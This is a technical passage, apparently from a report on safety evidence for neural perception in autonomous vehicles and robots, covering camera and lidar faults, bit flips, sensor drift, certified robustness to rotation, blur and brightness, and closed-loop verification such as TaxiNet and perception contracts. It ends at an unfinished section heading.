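A dead pixel can fall outside both of the usual norm balls and still do almost no harm. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed how each component of a camera can fail. They added 130 versions of these faults to street photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, and ran six car detectors on the altered images. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the cars and raises few false alarms.

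Scattering 500 black pixels over each image, which can change it by up to 38.7 in L2, lowered the worst-affected detector only from 88% to 84%. Coloured fringes, which appear when the camera's software fails to correct for the lens bending each colour slightly differently, did far more damage. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a mild case, the four single-camera detectors fell from 86–89% to 23–56%. A developer who ranked faults by L∞ would still put dead pixels first, because no change is larger in that norm than a white pixel going black.

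The other two detectors use a pair of cameras, and the fault affected only one camera of each pair. Their scores for three-dimensional boxes fell from 71% to 1% and from 58% to 2%. Such a detector works out the distance to an object from its sideways shift between the two images:

distance = f × B / shift,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. If f is 700 and B is 0.5 m, a pedestrian 20 m away has a shift of 17.5 pixels. Should a fault in one camera reduce that to 16.5, the estimate becomes 21.2 m. An error of one pixel has then produced an error of 1.2 m, more than twice what the shuttle's 50 cm requirement allows. The fringes may have ruined the three-dimensional scores in this way, since they displace the outlines of objects.

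Scratches and dirt on the lens mostly lowered the detectors' scores by a few points, but with water drops, one detector averaged 67% across five simulated patterns, with a worst result of 21%. That average depends on which five patterns the team chose, so it doesn't estimate how well the detector works with a wet lens.

A developer can check the effect of a single dead pixel by testing every possible position, without using a norm or a verifier. A one-megapixel image has a million places for a black pixel, so a computer that runs the network 1,000 times per second can test them all in about 17 minutes. The result is certain for that image. Testing every pair of black pixels at the same rate would take about 16 years.

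The test should also apply the fault to the raw sensor data, before software fills in the colours. Each light-sensitive cell in an ordinary colour camera measures only red, green or blue, and software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring cells. With the simplest method, a red cell that drops from 1 to 0 changes the red value of nine pixels: one by 1, four by a half and four by a quarter. The change has an L2 size of 1.5 and looks like a soft coloured dot. Ceccarelli and Secci instead blackened single pixels in the finished image.

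They also ran a driving network in the CARLA simulator, with one small camera image and the car's speed as its only inputs. Without faults, the car collided in 4 of 150 runs. A single dead pixel led to 5 collisions and banding to 6, while blur, strong noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst faults. The network had trained on images with missing pixels, blur and noise, so other networks may not tolerate dead pixels as well. Even with a completely black image, the car completed some of the runs on straight roads because it drove ahead and nothing was in the way, so a completed run is weak evidence that the perception worked.

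### Lidar faults and sensor fusion

If the furthest point is 50 m away, a lidar certificate that allows every point to move by up to 3 cm covers a scanner that has turned by 0.03°. A bumpy road can easily turn the scanner further.

A failed beam deletes points instead of moving them. If a scanner with 32 beams produces 60,000 points, losing one beam removes about 1,900. A certificate that covered the deletion of any 1,900 points would cover this fault, but it would also cover scans missing every point on a distant pedestrian, which is the same problem as with an oversized norm ball around an image. The developer needs a narrower region that contains only the scans with exactly one beam missing, and there are only 32 of these to test for each recording.

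Faults can also add points and, as with fog, a limit on how far points move doesn't cover this. In crosstalk, one scanner picks up another's pulses, and reflections from shiny surfaces can make an object appear where there is none.

In a car with several sensors, the harm depends on what the other sensors still see. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, injected 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault into Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines the two sensors. They generated 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and tested the fault only where Apollo drove safely without it. A genetic algorithm then searched for harmful settings, such as the angle of a loose scanner. A violation could be a collision, but also blocking other traffic, speeding, running a red light or not reaching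 the destination. Here are some of the average results over ten repetitions:

| Sensor | Fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Turned on its mounting | 0.6 |
| Camera | Dust on the lens | 1.8 |
| Camera | Wrong white balance | 9.4 |
| Camera | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar | Noise from faulty circuits | 51.0 |
| Lidar | Lost beams | 60.8 |
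| Lidar | Crosstalk | 78.6 |
| Lidar | Turned on its mounting | 95.0 |

These figures measure how often the genetic algorithm could find a harmful fault setting, not how often sensors fail. The algorithm is an attack, much like PGD, except that it varies the settings of a physical fault instead of the pixels. Choosing the settings at random produced fewer violations. The 95 for a turned scanner means that the algorithm could nearly always find a harmful angle, but a safety case would still need data on how often scanners get turned, and by how much.

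As evidence about faults, though, such a search is much more useful than a norm-bounded attack. Each failure has a cause that an engineer can look for and a mechanic can reproduce on a real car. Tian and colleagues reproduced failures on a vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered parts of the lens with paper, turned the scanner by hand and shone a strong torch at both sensors. On average, 60% of the selected violations recurred with the covered lens, 82% with the turned scanner and 92% with the torch. These figures can be used to check the simulator but not to estimate risk, because the cases were selected for being harmful in simulation.

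Tian and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sensors to how Apollo uses them. Apollo takes obstacle positions mainly from the lidar, which can make up for a slightly misaligned camera, but the camera can't correct false distances from the lidar. The torch was so harmful because it blinded both sensors at once.

The white-balance fault caused violations in only two situations. A reddish tint made Apollo classify a green traffic light as red, and a yellowish tint made it classify a yellow light as green.

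### Late, lost and frozen frames

A frozen camera keeps sending the same picture. The network may label it correctly every time, and a verifier may prove that the label is stable, because the picture's only fault is that it is out of date. At 40 km/h, the shuttle travels 11 m during a one-second freeze, and a pedestrian who steps onto the road in that second doesn't appear in any frame.

If a frame is lost, there is no input to perturb, so norm-bounded robustness is undefined. The safety case has to cover what the software does next, which may be to reuse the last output, predict where surrounding people and objects have moved, or brake.

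Late frames are a particular problem for sensor fusion. If the lidar scan is 100 milliseconds older than the camera image, the shuttle has moved 1.1 m between the two. A pedestrian's outline in the image may then no longer match the pedestrian's lidar points, although both sensors measured correctly. Separate robustness proofs for the camera and lidar networks would still hold despite this mismatch.

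When a network takes several consecutive frames as input, a repeated frame changes that input by the difference between the repeated frame and the one that should have arrived. In a moving vehicle, this difference is usually far outside the norm limits.

*FaultGene* (2026) describes a setup for testing timing faults, in which driving software runs on physical hardware while a simulator supplies the traffic. The setup delays the time stamps of the sensor data by controlled amounts and treats a frame as lost once the delay exceeds what the perception network can tolerate. It can also shift a sensor's recorded position and orientation to simulate the sensor being knocked.

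### Bit flips in the processor

A stray particle or a worn circuit can turn a 0 into a 1 in the computer's memory or in the middle of a calculation. The image is still correct, but the network that processes it is no longer the one the verifier checked.

The two-pixel network from the second section shows what a single flip can do. Its first neuron calculates h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), so its weight for the second pixel is −1. Suppose the bit that stores the minus sign flips. Then h₁ becomes max(0, x₁ + x₂), which is 28 for the original pixels (16, 12), and the score is

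s = 12 − 28 + 1 = −15.

The network now misclassifies the unaltered image, although the proof of robustness at radius 4 was correct.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips and how the computer stores the number. In a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸. Quantising weights to 8-bit integers limits the damage, because no single flip can then change a value by more than half of the available range.

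A developer could bound the weights instead of the pixels and prove that the output stays the same when every weight changes slightly. Such a proof would suit rounding errors, but a bit flip can change a floating-point weight to 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is outside any useful bound. For small networks, it is easier to test each flip separately. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 8 million possible single flips, and testing them all takes a little over two hours per image at 1,000 runs per second. These tests cover only the stored weights and omit flips in intermediate results, which usually affect a single frame but can happen in many more places.

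The *FaultGene* setup flips chosen bits in the registers of the main processor and the graphics processor, and lets the errors spread through the rest of the driving calculations. This matters because a wrong output in one frame may do no harm if the next 30 are right, whereas a flipped weight can persist until the computer reloads the network. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips in stored data, but it may not protect the registers and arithmetic circuits. A safety case would need flip rates for the particular chip and the share of flips that change what the vehicle does, neither of which a robustness certificate provides.

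### When a working sensor changes

The shuttle's operator may replace a discontinued camera with a newer one, or install an update that makes night images look better. Either change can immediately invalidate the old test results, but it fits none of the five categories that Possenti and colleagues use because nothing is broken.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) separates two distributions that the word "domain" tends to conflate, that of the world (streets, weather, people) and that of the sensor data this world produces. Ageing or a new camera changes the sensor data even if the world stays the same. The paper covers only fault-free systems that do not undergo major adaptations, such as the addition of a new type of sensor. That limit is reasonable for a paper, but a vehicle may stay in service for 15 years, during which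 its sensors can age, fail or be replaced.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies defective sensors and bad weather as covariate shift, where the data look different but mean the same thing. It lists adversarial inputs as a separate kind of threat. This division suits a safety case, which needs separate evidence for each kind of threat.

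Even a minor camera update can move an image outside the norm ball. Cameras brighten the darker parts of a picture by raising the measured light, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power below 1. If an update changes that power from 1/2.2 to 1/2, a surface with a measured light value of 0.12 drops from about 0.381 to 0.346 in the finished image. People would barely notice this change of about 9/255, but it slightly exceeds the common limit of 8/255.

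A developer who stored the raw sensor data can test such an update without a proof by processing the data with the new software and running the network again on every test image. Stored JPEG files are a poor substitute because the old processing and compression discarded some of the information. For a new lens or image sensor, the developer has to make new recordings, preferably with the old and new cameras side by side on the same vehicle, so that any difference in the results comes from the camera and not from different scenes.

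Ageing is harder to notice because it is gradual. If a lens darkens images by 2 brightness levels a month, each month's images are within a certified radius of 4 of the previous month's. After three months, though, they differ from the original test images by 6 levels, so the certificates no longer apply. Somebody therefore has to measure the camera against a fixed reference, such as a test card, and decide in advance how much drift would invalidate the evidence.

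### Robots with a moved camera

Apollo could cope with a turned camera because it had lidar, but many robots estimate positions from cameras alone. For example, a warehouse robot with a camera 1 m above the floor might estimate the distance to a box from the angle between the horizon and the base of the box. For a box 5 m away, that angle is 11.3°. If a 1° camera tilt makes the angle appear to be 10.3°, the robot places the box at 5.5 m.

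Robot arms increasingly use vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten of these policies on simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. They moved the main camera, changed the lighting and added noise or blur to the images, among other things. These are the success rates for some of the policies:

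| Policy | Original | Moved camera | Changed light | Noise or blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 51.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 25.3% |

The policies' original scores did not predict their scores with a moved camera. UniVLA originally scored almost 10 points above π0-fast, but with a moved camera it scored 62 points below π0-fast.

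Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. They moved the camera by up to 75° around the scene, or to as much as twice its original distance, which is further than a loose screw would let it move. They also turned it in place by between 2° and 10°, which is much closer to what happens when somebody bumps into a camera stand. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives separate results for three kinds of camera shift. A policy trained only with the standard view succeeded in 91.1% of the standard tasks, and in 1.1%, 13.2% and 45.7% of those with shifted cameras. If these figures follow the order in LIBERO-Plus (distance, position, direction), turning the camera reduced the success rate least, but still cut it in half.

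Training can repair much of this. The same policy design reached 87.2% with shifted cameras after training on pairs of images showing one moment from two viewpoints, and it did no worse with the standard view. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate with moved cameras from 55.6% to 92.8%. In both cases the training included the kind of change being tested, so the policies may not cope with other faults, such as a scratched lens.

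A policy can score well overall but poorly when cameras are moved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the best total in its comparison, 87.8%, but only 60.9% with moved cameras, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. *DIVA* (2026) lists camera changes as 1,599 of the benchmark's 10,030 test cases, so a policy that failed all of them and succeeded at everything else would still score 84%. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% under changed light but 69.7% with moved cameras. The safety case for a robot arm should use the figure for each type of change, weighted by how often that change happens in the factory.

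Fei and colleagues also replaced the main camera's image with black frames. Three policies that had a second camera on the robot's wrist still completed 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of the tasks, but success fell to almost zero when both cameras were black. An arm that keeps moving after losing its view of the room could be more dangerous than one that stops. LIBERO-Plus counts completed tasks, so its scores do not distinguish a failure in which the arm misses the bowl from one in which it would hit somebody's hand.

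## Can proofs cover physical changes and vehicle behaviour?

A developer can replace the norm ball with the set of images that a physical change can produce. Write x for the stored image and θ (theta) for the size of the change, such as the angle by which a camera has turned. A function g(x, θ) calculates the changed image, and the property to prove is

for all θ between θ_min and θ_max, f(g(x, θ)) is correct.

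These proofs can cover large, ordinary changes that a norm ball leaves out. Each relies on g matching what happens in front of and inside a real camera, which the verifier cannot check. Some researchers also go beyond the network's output and prove that the vehicle stays on its path.

### Brightness as a single parameter

The simplest example adds the same amount b to every pixel value:

g(x, b) = x + b.

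A norm ball large enough to contain a visibly brighter image also contains images in which the pedestrian has vanished. The brightened images form only a straight line through that ball. In every image on that line, the pedestrian differs from the wall by the same amount, so the correct output stays the same.

The two-pixel network shows how much this helps. Its original input is (16, 12), and adding b to both pixels leaves their difference at 4. The first neuron therefore stays at 4, the second becomes 12 + 2b (as long as b is at least −6), and the score is

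s = 12 + 2b − 4 + 1 = 9 + 2b.

The score is positive for every b above −4.5, so the network is right when the image gets 4 levels darker or 100 levels brighter. An L∞ ball of radius 5 contains an image the network gets wrong, (16, 7), but that image is not a brighter or darker version of the original.

Engineers can use an existing verifier by putting an extra layer in front of the network. This layer takes only b as input and outputs the image x + b. The verifier then has one input to vary instead of one for every pixel value, and if its first bounds are too loose, it can split the range of b into small pieces with little computation.

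The weak point is the formula used to describe the physical change. A longer exposure multiplies the light that reaches the sensor, so a gain, g(x, a) = a·x, describes it better than an added constant. With a gain, the score of the two-pixel network is 24a − 15, and the network fails once a drops below 0.625. The proof about added brightness does not cover this failure. Pixel values also stop at 255. If a pedestrian's pale coat has a brightness of 235 and the wall behind it 250, adding 25 turns both into 255 and the pedestrian disappears, so the developer still has to check that the correct output stays the same across the range of brightness changes.

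### Rotation and camera movement

Rotation is harder because it moves content between pixels. Software computes each pixel in the rotated image by finding where that point was in the original and interpolating between the four nearest pixels. As the angle grows, a pixel near the edge of a traffic sign may go from black to white to grey, and there is no simple formula for this change that a verifier could use directly.

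In 2019, Mislav Balunović and colleagues published DeepG, which encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. For the lower line, it works in three steps:

1. Calculate the rotated image at a sample of angles and fit a line that lies below the pixel's value at all of them.
2. Work out a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change.
3. Lower the line by enough to make it valid between the samples too.

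Suppose the gap can change by at most 20 brightness levels per degree and the samples are 0.1° apart. No angle is more than 0.05° from a sample, so lowering the line by 1 level covers the angles between samples. A standard verifier then uses these lines as the limits on its input.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made the method much faster by calculating the lines for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, also reran DeepG. The network classified 74 of 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly, and both methods certified 65 for every rotation of up to 10° either way. DeepG took about 40 minutes per image on an ordinary processor, and the new method took 7.6 seconds. On TinyImageNet, the new method certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°.

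Narrow ranges give tighter lines, so the tools cut a wide range into pieces and prove each piece separately. For rotations of handwritten digits by up to 30°, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of images with pieces of 6° and 98% with pieces of 1°. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead uses several joined lines to follow the curve, which raised the 86% to 91% but took about 25 times as long.

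The proof for an image fails if any piece fails, which makes wide ranges difficult. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) cut a range of ±40° into 200 pieces. The verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces but the whole range for only 15% of the images. A safety case that quoted only the 82.1% would be misleading.

Rotating a flat picture corresponds to a camera that rolls around its line of sight. A camera that turns sideways or moves also changes the perspective, and Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method to this case. A homography is the formula that relates two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. Here are some of their results for 100 images from each dataset:

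| Camera change | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down), 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right), 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

The verifier ran out of time in 178 runs across all the camera changes, so the zeros don't mean that every sign network fails on every sign. For a network used to inform pilots whether the runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1°.

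They interpret this as limited robustness to camera motion. That is plausible for turns, since 1° can shift the image by a dozen pixels, but odd for movement. With a focal length of 700 pixels, moving the camera sideways by 10 cm shifts a runway 300 m away by about a quarter of a pixel, so many of the missing certificates may come from loose bounds rather than real mistakes.

Durand and colleagues assume a flat scene, a known lens and no object that hides another as the camera moves. If the camera only turns, without changing position, their formula is exact even when the scene isn't flat, which covers a loose mounting fairly well. If the camera changes position, the flat-scene assumption fails on an ordinary street. When the shuttle's camera shifts sideways by 10 cm, a pedestrian 10 m away shifts by 7 pixels in the image and a wall 20 m away by 3.5. A strip of wall that the pedestrian was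 hiding comes into view, and no formula can recover it from the stored image.

The same difficulty arises at the edges of the picture. A real camera that turns left captures more of the street on that side, but the original image doesn't contain that part of the scene, so the software has to fill the gap with made-up pixels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for a yaw of up to 2.5° was 34% when Durand and colleagues filled the gap with black and 42% when they filled it with a reflection of the image.

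### Blur and haze

When a camera shakes during the exposure, each pixel records an average of what passed in front of it. A small table of weights, called a kernel, describes the average. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, add a strength z, so that the image is sharp at z = 0 and fully blurred at z = 1. For three pixels in the direction of the shake, the weights are

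z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3.

If the three pixels are 50, 128 and 230, the middle one rises from 128 to 132 at half strength and to 136 at full strength. Every pixel changes linearly with z, so the same kind of extra layer used for brightness can represent the blur without approximation.

That makes the proofs feasible for fairly large networks. Brückner and Lomuscio tested ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters, on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. For each image and kernel, the verifier either proved robustness up to full blur strength or found a counterexample. It proved robustness for 32 images with a 3 × 3 kernel that blurs equally in all directions, and for 10 with a 9 × 9 kernel. An earlier method, which allows every kernel of a given size at once and treats the pixels as independent, proved robustness for none of the images even at 3 × 3.

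Brückner and Lomuscio acknowledge that every kernel needs its own proof, so shake at 45° and shake at 90° are separate cases. Proofs at two angles provide little evidence about the angles between them, because the direction can matter a lot. In their results for handwritten digits, with a 9 × 9 kernel at full strength, the verifier proved 36 of 45 cases for shake at 90° but only 13 at 135°.

The strength z is also not quite a physical quantity. At z = 0.5 with a long kernel, the image is an average of a sharp picture and a heavily blurred one, whereas a camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter blur. A proof of robustness for every z from 0 to 1 with a 9-pixel blur therefore doesn't cover a 5-pixel blur.

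The manufacturer's model of the blur may be more accurate but too complicated for the verifier. In *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study on a wildfire detector, engineers trained a second network to approximate the manufacturer's blur formula and verified the two networks together. They argue that the approximation error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. This may well be true, but it is an empirical claim that the formal proof relies on, so the safety case should list it as a separate premise supported by its own measurements.

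Haze can also have a single parameter. *DeepCert* (2021) uses

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε here is its density, not the radius of a ball. This is the physical formula for fog with the distance left out. No single ε suits both a near pedestrian and a far one, so the set of hazy images does not contain the foggy street at all, however wide the range. A developer who knows the distance to each surface, for example from lidar, could use the fog's density β as the parameter instead and calculate the right contrast for each pixel.

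### Random camera positions instead of random noise

Randomised smoothing can also use physical parameters. The developer draws random values of the parameter θ instead of adding noise to the pixels, creates the changed images and takes the class the network outputs most often. The radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p) is then in the units of θ.

Using random brightness shifts instead of pixel noise can certify much larger changes in brightness. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 and 99% of the votes agree, the certified shift is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1. On a 224 × 224 colour image, that is an L2 distance of about 90, compared with 1.16 for the pixel-noise certificate with the same share of votes.

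This calculation relies on two brightness shifts in a row being equivalent to one larger shift. *TSS* (2021) calls such changes resolvable. Rotation isn't resolvable, because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so two in a row blur the image more than one does. The certificate has to allow for this interpolation error, which makes it weaker. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to further changes and reports lower certified accuracy for those that aren't resolvable, including most kinds of blur.

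*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu et al., 2022) applies the idea to a moving camera. The method needs a three-dimensional model of the scene to create the view from each random position, which is slow because there are so many views. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduces the time needed by sampling in the image instead of in space.

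To take the vote while driving, the shuttle would need many shifted views of every camera frame, including views of surfaces its camera cannot see. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* calls the small chance of a false certificate unacceptable for safety-critical use and proposes a deterministic method. This standard seems too strict, since the top claim of a safety case is itself a limit on a probability. A scene model that leaves out the parked cars is a bigger problem than one false certificate in 1,000.

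### Lidar and combined sensors

For a lidar scanner that has turned on its mounting, g simply rotates every point by the same angle around the scanner, with no interpolation. To cover a 1° turn, a certificate that limits only how far each point moves would have to let each point 50 m away move 87 cm in any direction, which could scatter a pedestrian's points over the road.

The difficult part is deciding what the correct output is. A network that works perfectly on the turned scan reports each pedestrian where the scan shows them. It therefore places a pedestrian 30 m away 52 cm from their true position, which violates the shuttle's 50 cm requirement. Making the network more robust cannot correct this error, because the scan contains no sign that the scanner has turned. The developer can prove that the network still finds the pedestrian, but needs a separate calibration check to keep the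 scanner's rotation small.

When a car combines a camera with lidar, one parameter can change both inputs. If the car ahead turns by 10°, its outline in the image and its points in the scan turn together. Separate certificates for the camera and the lidar would also have to cover impossible combinations, such as a car that turns in the image but not in the scan, and might still miss a failure of the combined system. Researchers have used smoothing to certify combined detectors in simulated scenes where vehicles turn or shift position.

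A shared parameter could also handle fog, though the two sensors respond differently. In fog that leaves the camera 47% of the contrast at 50 m, only about 22% of the laser pulse's light survives, because the pulse crosses the fog twice. Whether the pedestrian's points vanish then depends on their clothing and on the weakest echo the scanner accepts, so g would have to include both.

### Changes without a formula

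There is no known formula for turning a picture of a street at noon into one of the same street at dusk. One solution is a generative model, a network G trained on many photographs to produce an image from a short list of numbers z. If changing one of these numbers makes the scene darker, with longer shadows and lit windows, the developer can feed G's output into the perception network f and prove that f(G(z)) is correct for every z in a range.

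Brückner and Lomuscio mention such proofs among the existing methods for complicated changes. Durand and colleagues describe a variant that encodes the image first and then varies the encoding. This variant is very efficient but alters the network under test.

The proof covers only the images that G can produce, and a real photograph at dusk will rarely be exactly one of them. If the closest image that G can produce differs from the photograph by a root mean square of 0.05, the L2 distance for a 224 × 224 colour image is about 19, far larger than the radius of any norm-bounded certificate that could cover the difference. G may also never produce rare but important cases, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes between two headlights. A developer can measure the distance between real photographs and G's closest images using photographs that G did not train on. Missing cases are harder to measure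 because those photographs may lack them too.

### From labels to the path of a vehicle

A wrong output matters only if it makes the vehicle do something dangerous. Proofs about behaviour therefore include the controller and the way the vehicle moves.

The best-known test case is TaxiNet, a research network from Boeing for aircraft that taxi along a runway. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it from an onboard camera image. A simple controller uses both estimates to steer. This forms a closed loop, because steering moves the aircraft, which changes the next image.

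In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified such a loop with a generative model. Their generator produced a runway image from the aircraft's position and angle, plus a few numbers for other variation in the picture. They joined it to a small network that did TaxiNet's job. They then divided the possible positions and angles into small cells and, for each cell, calculated

1. the range of steering commands that the network could give for any image from that cell, and
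2. all the cells that the aircraft could reach next with those commands.

Repeating this shows where the aircraft can end up. The researchers could guarantee that it would stay on the runway and move towards the centre, but only for images that the generator can produce. They acknowledged this limit and proposed a way to measure how many plausible images the generator misses.

Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) avoided the generator by counting how often TaxiNet gave each wrong answer on labelled images and putting these rates into a probabilistic model of the taxiing aircraft. This gives a probability of leaving the runway instead of a guarantee. It also needs an assumption about how errors in successive frames are related, because a patch of glare that causes an error in one frame will probably cause another in the next.

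Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois use the term "perception contract" for a limit on perception error within which the controller provably keeps the vehicle safe. Engineers prove this about the controller first, and then check whether the network's error stays within the limit.

A simplified example shows what such a contract looks like. Let p be the aircraft's distance to the right of the centreline in metres, and let the controller correct a fifth of the estimated distance at each step:

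new p = p − 0.2 × (estimate of p).

The aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centreline. When it is exactly on the line, any estimate between −25 and 25 m keeps it inside the limit, so almost no error is dangerous. When it is at the right-hand edge, at p = 5, the estimate must not be negative. In other words, the network only has to avoid placing the aircraft on the wrong side of the line. (A real contract would include the angle as well.)

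This is a much better target than local robustness. An estimate that jumps from 5 m to 3 m because of a faint pattern violates most robustness tolerances but does no harm here. An estimate stuck at −1 m is perfectly robust and causes the aircraft to leave the runway.

The hard part is still showing that the network keeps its errors within the contract's limit on real images. No formula describes all the images from a given position, so this usually means testing on a sample of them. The guarantee for the whole loop is then no stronger than the evidence from that sample.

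Researchers are also extending verification to robot arms. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) deals with the range of actions a policy can output when its view changes, and uses a training method that shrinks this range. Such a range might support the claim that the gripper stays away from a person's hand, but only when combined with a model of how the arm moves.

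### A norm-bounded certificate for vehicle speed

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extends an ordinary L2 certificate to the control of a car. Its network classifies road images as sunny, light rain, heavy rain or snow. Each class corresponds to a range of cornering stiffness, a measure of how strongly the tyres resist sliding sideways. The range is 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian for sunny weather and 20,000 to 40,000 for snow. The control software uses this range to choose the highest safe speed and adjust the steering.

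The network uses randomised smoothing, with one useful change. Mistaking heavy rain for snow only makes the car slower, so Yang and colleagues define a set of safe answers for each condition. The certificate then only has to rule out the others:

τ = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)),

where p_a is the top answer's share of the votes and p_b is the share of the most popular unsafe answer. Suppose that in heavy rain 55% of the votes are for heavy rain, 40% for snow and 5% for light rain, with σ = 0.25. A certificate that treats snow as an error has a radius of 0.05. If only light rain counts as unsafe, the radius is 0.22. A safety engineer would want exactly this distinction, and plain local robustness doesn't make it.

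Yang and colleagues attacked the images to make the car drive too fast. They measured the result as instability, which is zero when the car stays near the centre of its lane:

| Images | No attack | Attack on the ordinary network | Attack on the smoothed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 0 | 200 | 6.36 |
| RTK, real road surfaces | 0 | 37.5 | 18.99 |
| RobotCar, real weather | 0 | 61.5 | 6.82 |

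The last column uses the noise level that worked best for each dataset. With the heaviest noise, the instability on CARLA was 25. In a second version, the network estimates the stiffness directly and smoothing takes the median. The attack again raised the ordinary network's instability to 200, but the smoothed network's instability stayed at zero on all three datasets. However, the second version drove much more slowly, even without an attack.

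These are large improvements, but they don't test the theorem. The certified L2 radii were between 0.55 and 2.26. Yang and colleagues give the attack size as 255 without naming the norm. If it is an L∞ limit on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the attacker could replace the whole image and no certificate would apply. If it is an L2 limit on that scale, it equals 1.0 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is within some of the certified radii but not others. The effect on speed is also unclear. An attack meant to slow the car in CARLA reduced its average speed from about 28 to 13 according to the text, but only to 27.36 according to the table.

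The theorem about the controller also doesn't cover every safe answer, because it assumes that the stiffness range contains the true value. If the network mistakes heavy rain for snow, the controller receives a range of 20,000 to 40,000 when the true stiffness may be 50,000. A slower car is presumably still stable, but that needs a separate proof.

The link from weather to grip is the most doubtful premise in practice. On a clear but icy winter morning, the network would correctly classify the weather as "sunny" and the certificate would be valid, but the car would drive far too fast. Even when every premise holds, the proof shows only that the car keeps to its lane, not that it avoids pedestrians.

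### What a developer could claim

With a proof over camera angles, the shuttle's developer could claim that the detector reports the pedestrians in certain test images at every angle within 1° of the correct mounting. This is a better claim than one about a norm ball, because a mechanic can measure the angle and the developer can explain where the 1° limit comes from. It also covers a real fault from the list of camera faults.

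Somebody has to check the formula against a real camera. The developer can turn the camera by 1° on a test stand and compare its picture with the calculated one. The two will never match exactly. If they are misaligned by a tenth of a pixel, values along a sharp edge with a contrast of 100 levels differ by 10 levels. A small norm ball is useful here. The developer can try to prove that the network is right for

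g(x, θ) + δ, with every value of δ at most 10 levels,

so that the physical parameter covers the large change and the ball covers what the formula gets wrong. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* proposes a proof of this type for blur combined with independent noise, and points out that existing tools handle the two separately. A radius of 10 levels is already more than the usual 8, though, so the combined proof may fail on most networks.

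Testing is a good alternative to proof when there is only one parameter. A computer can try every angle from −1° to 1° in steps of 0.01° with 201 runs of the network, and a failure that occurs only between two steps is unlikely to matter much. It can also use real pictures from the test stand, which need no formula. Proofs become more attractive with several parameters, because six parameters with 100 steps each make a trillion combinations, too many to test. But the verifier also has to split the ranges of all six parameters, and most published results vary only one or two at a time, while a shuttle on a wet evening can have a slightly turned camera, a dirty lens, motion blur and low light all at once.

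*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for whole learning-enabled systems. It recommends analysing the complete system as well as the network, and aiming for statistical guarantees that carry over between the two. This is probably right for the shuttle's detector, because a proof about physical changes, like a norm-bounded one, still starts from stored test images.

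## Can local robustness be turned into a failure rate?

To support the top claim in the safety case, the shuttle's developer needs to know how likely the detector is to be wrong on the next input. To get this probability from robustness results, the developer also needs to know how often each kind of input occurs in use and how often the detector gets that kind wrong.

A group based mainly at the University of Liverpool has built a model that combines these numbers. The basic sum is correct, but for camera images the estimates it uses are too uncertain for a safety case. Ordinary statistical testing gives a more trustworthy failure rate if the test inputs are independent.

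### The operational profile

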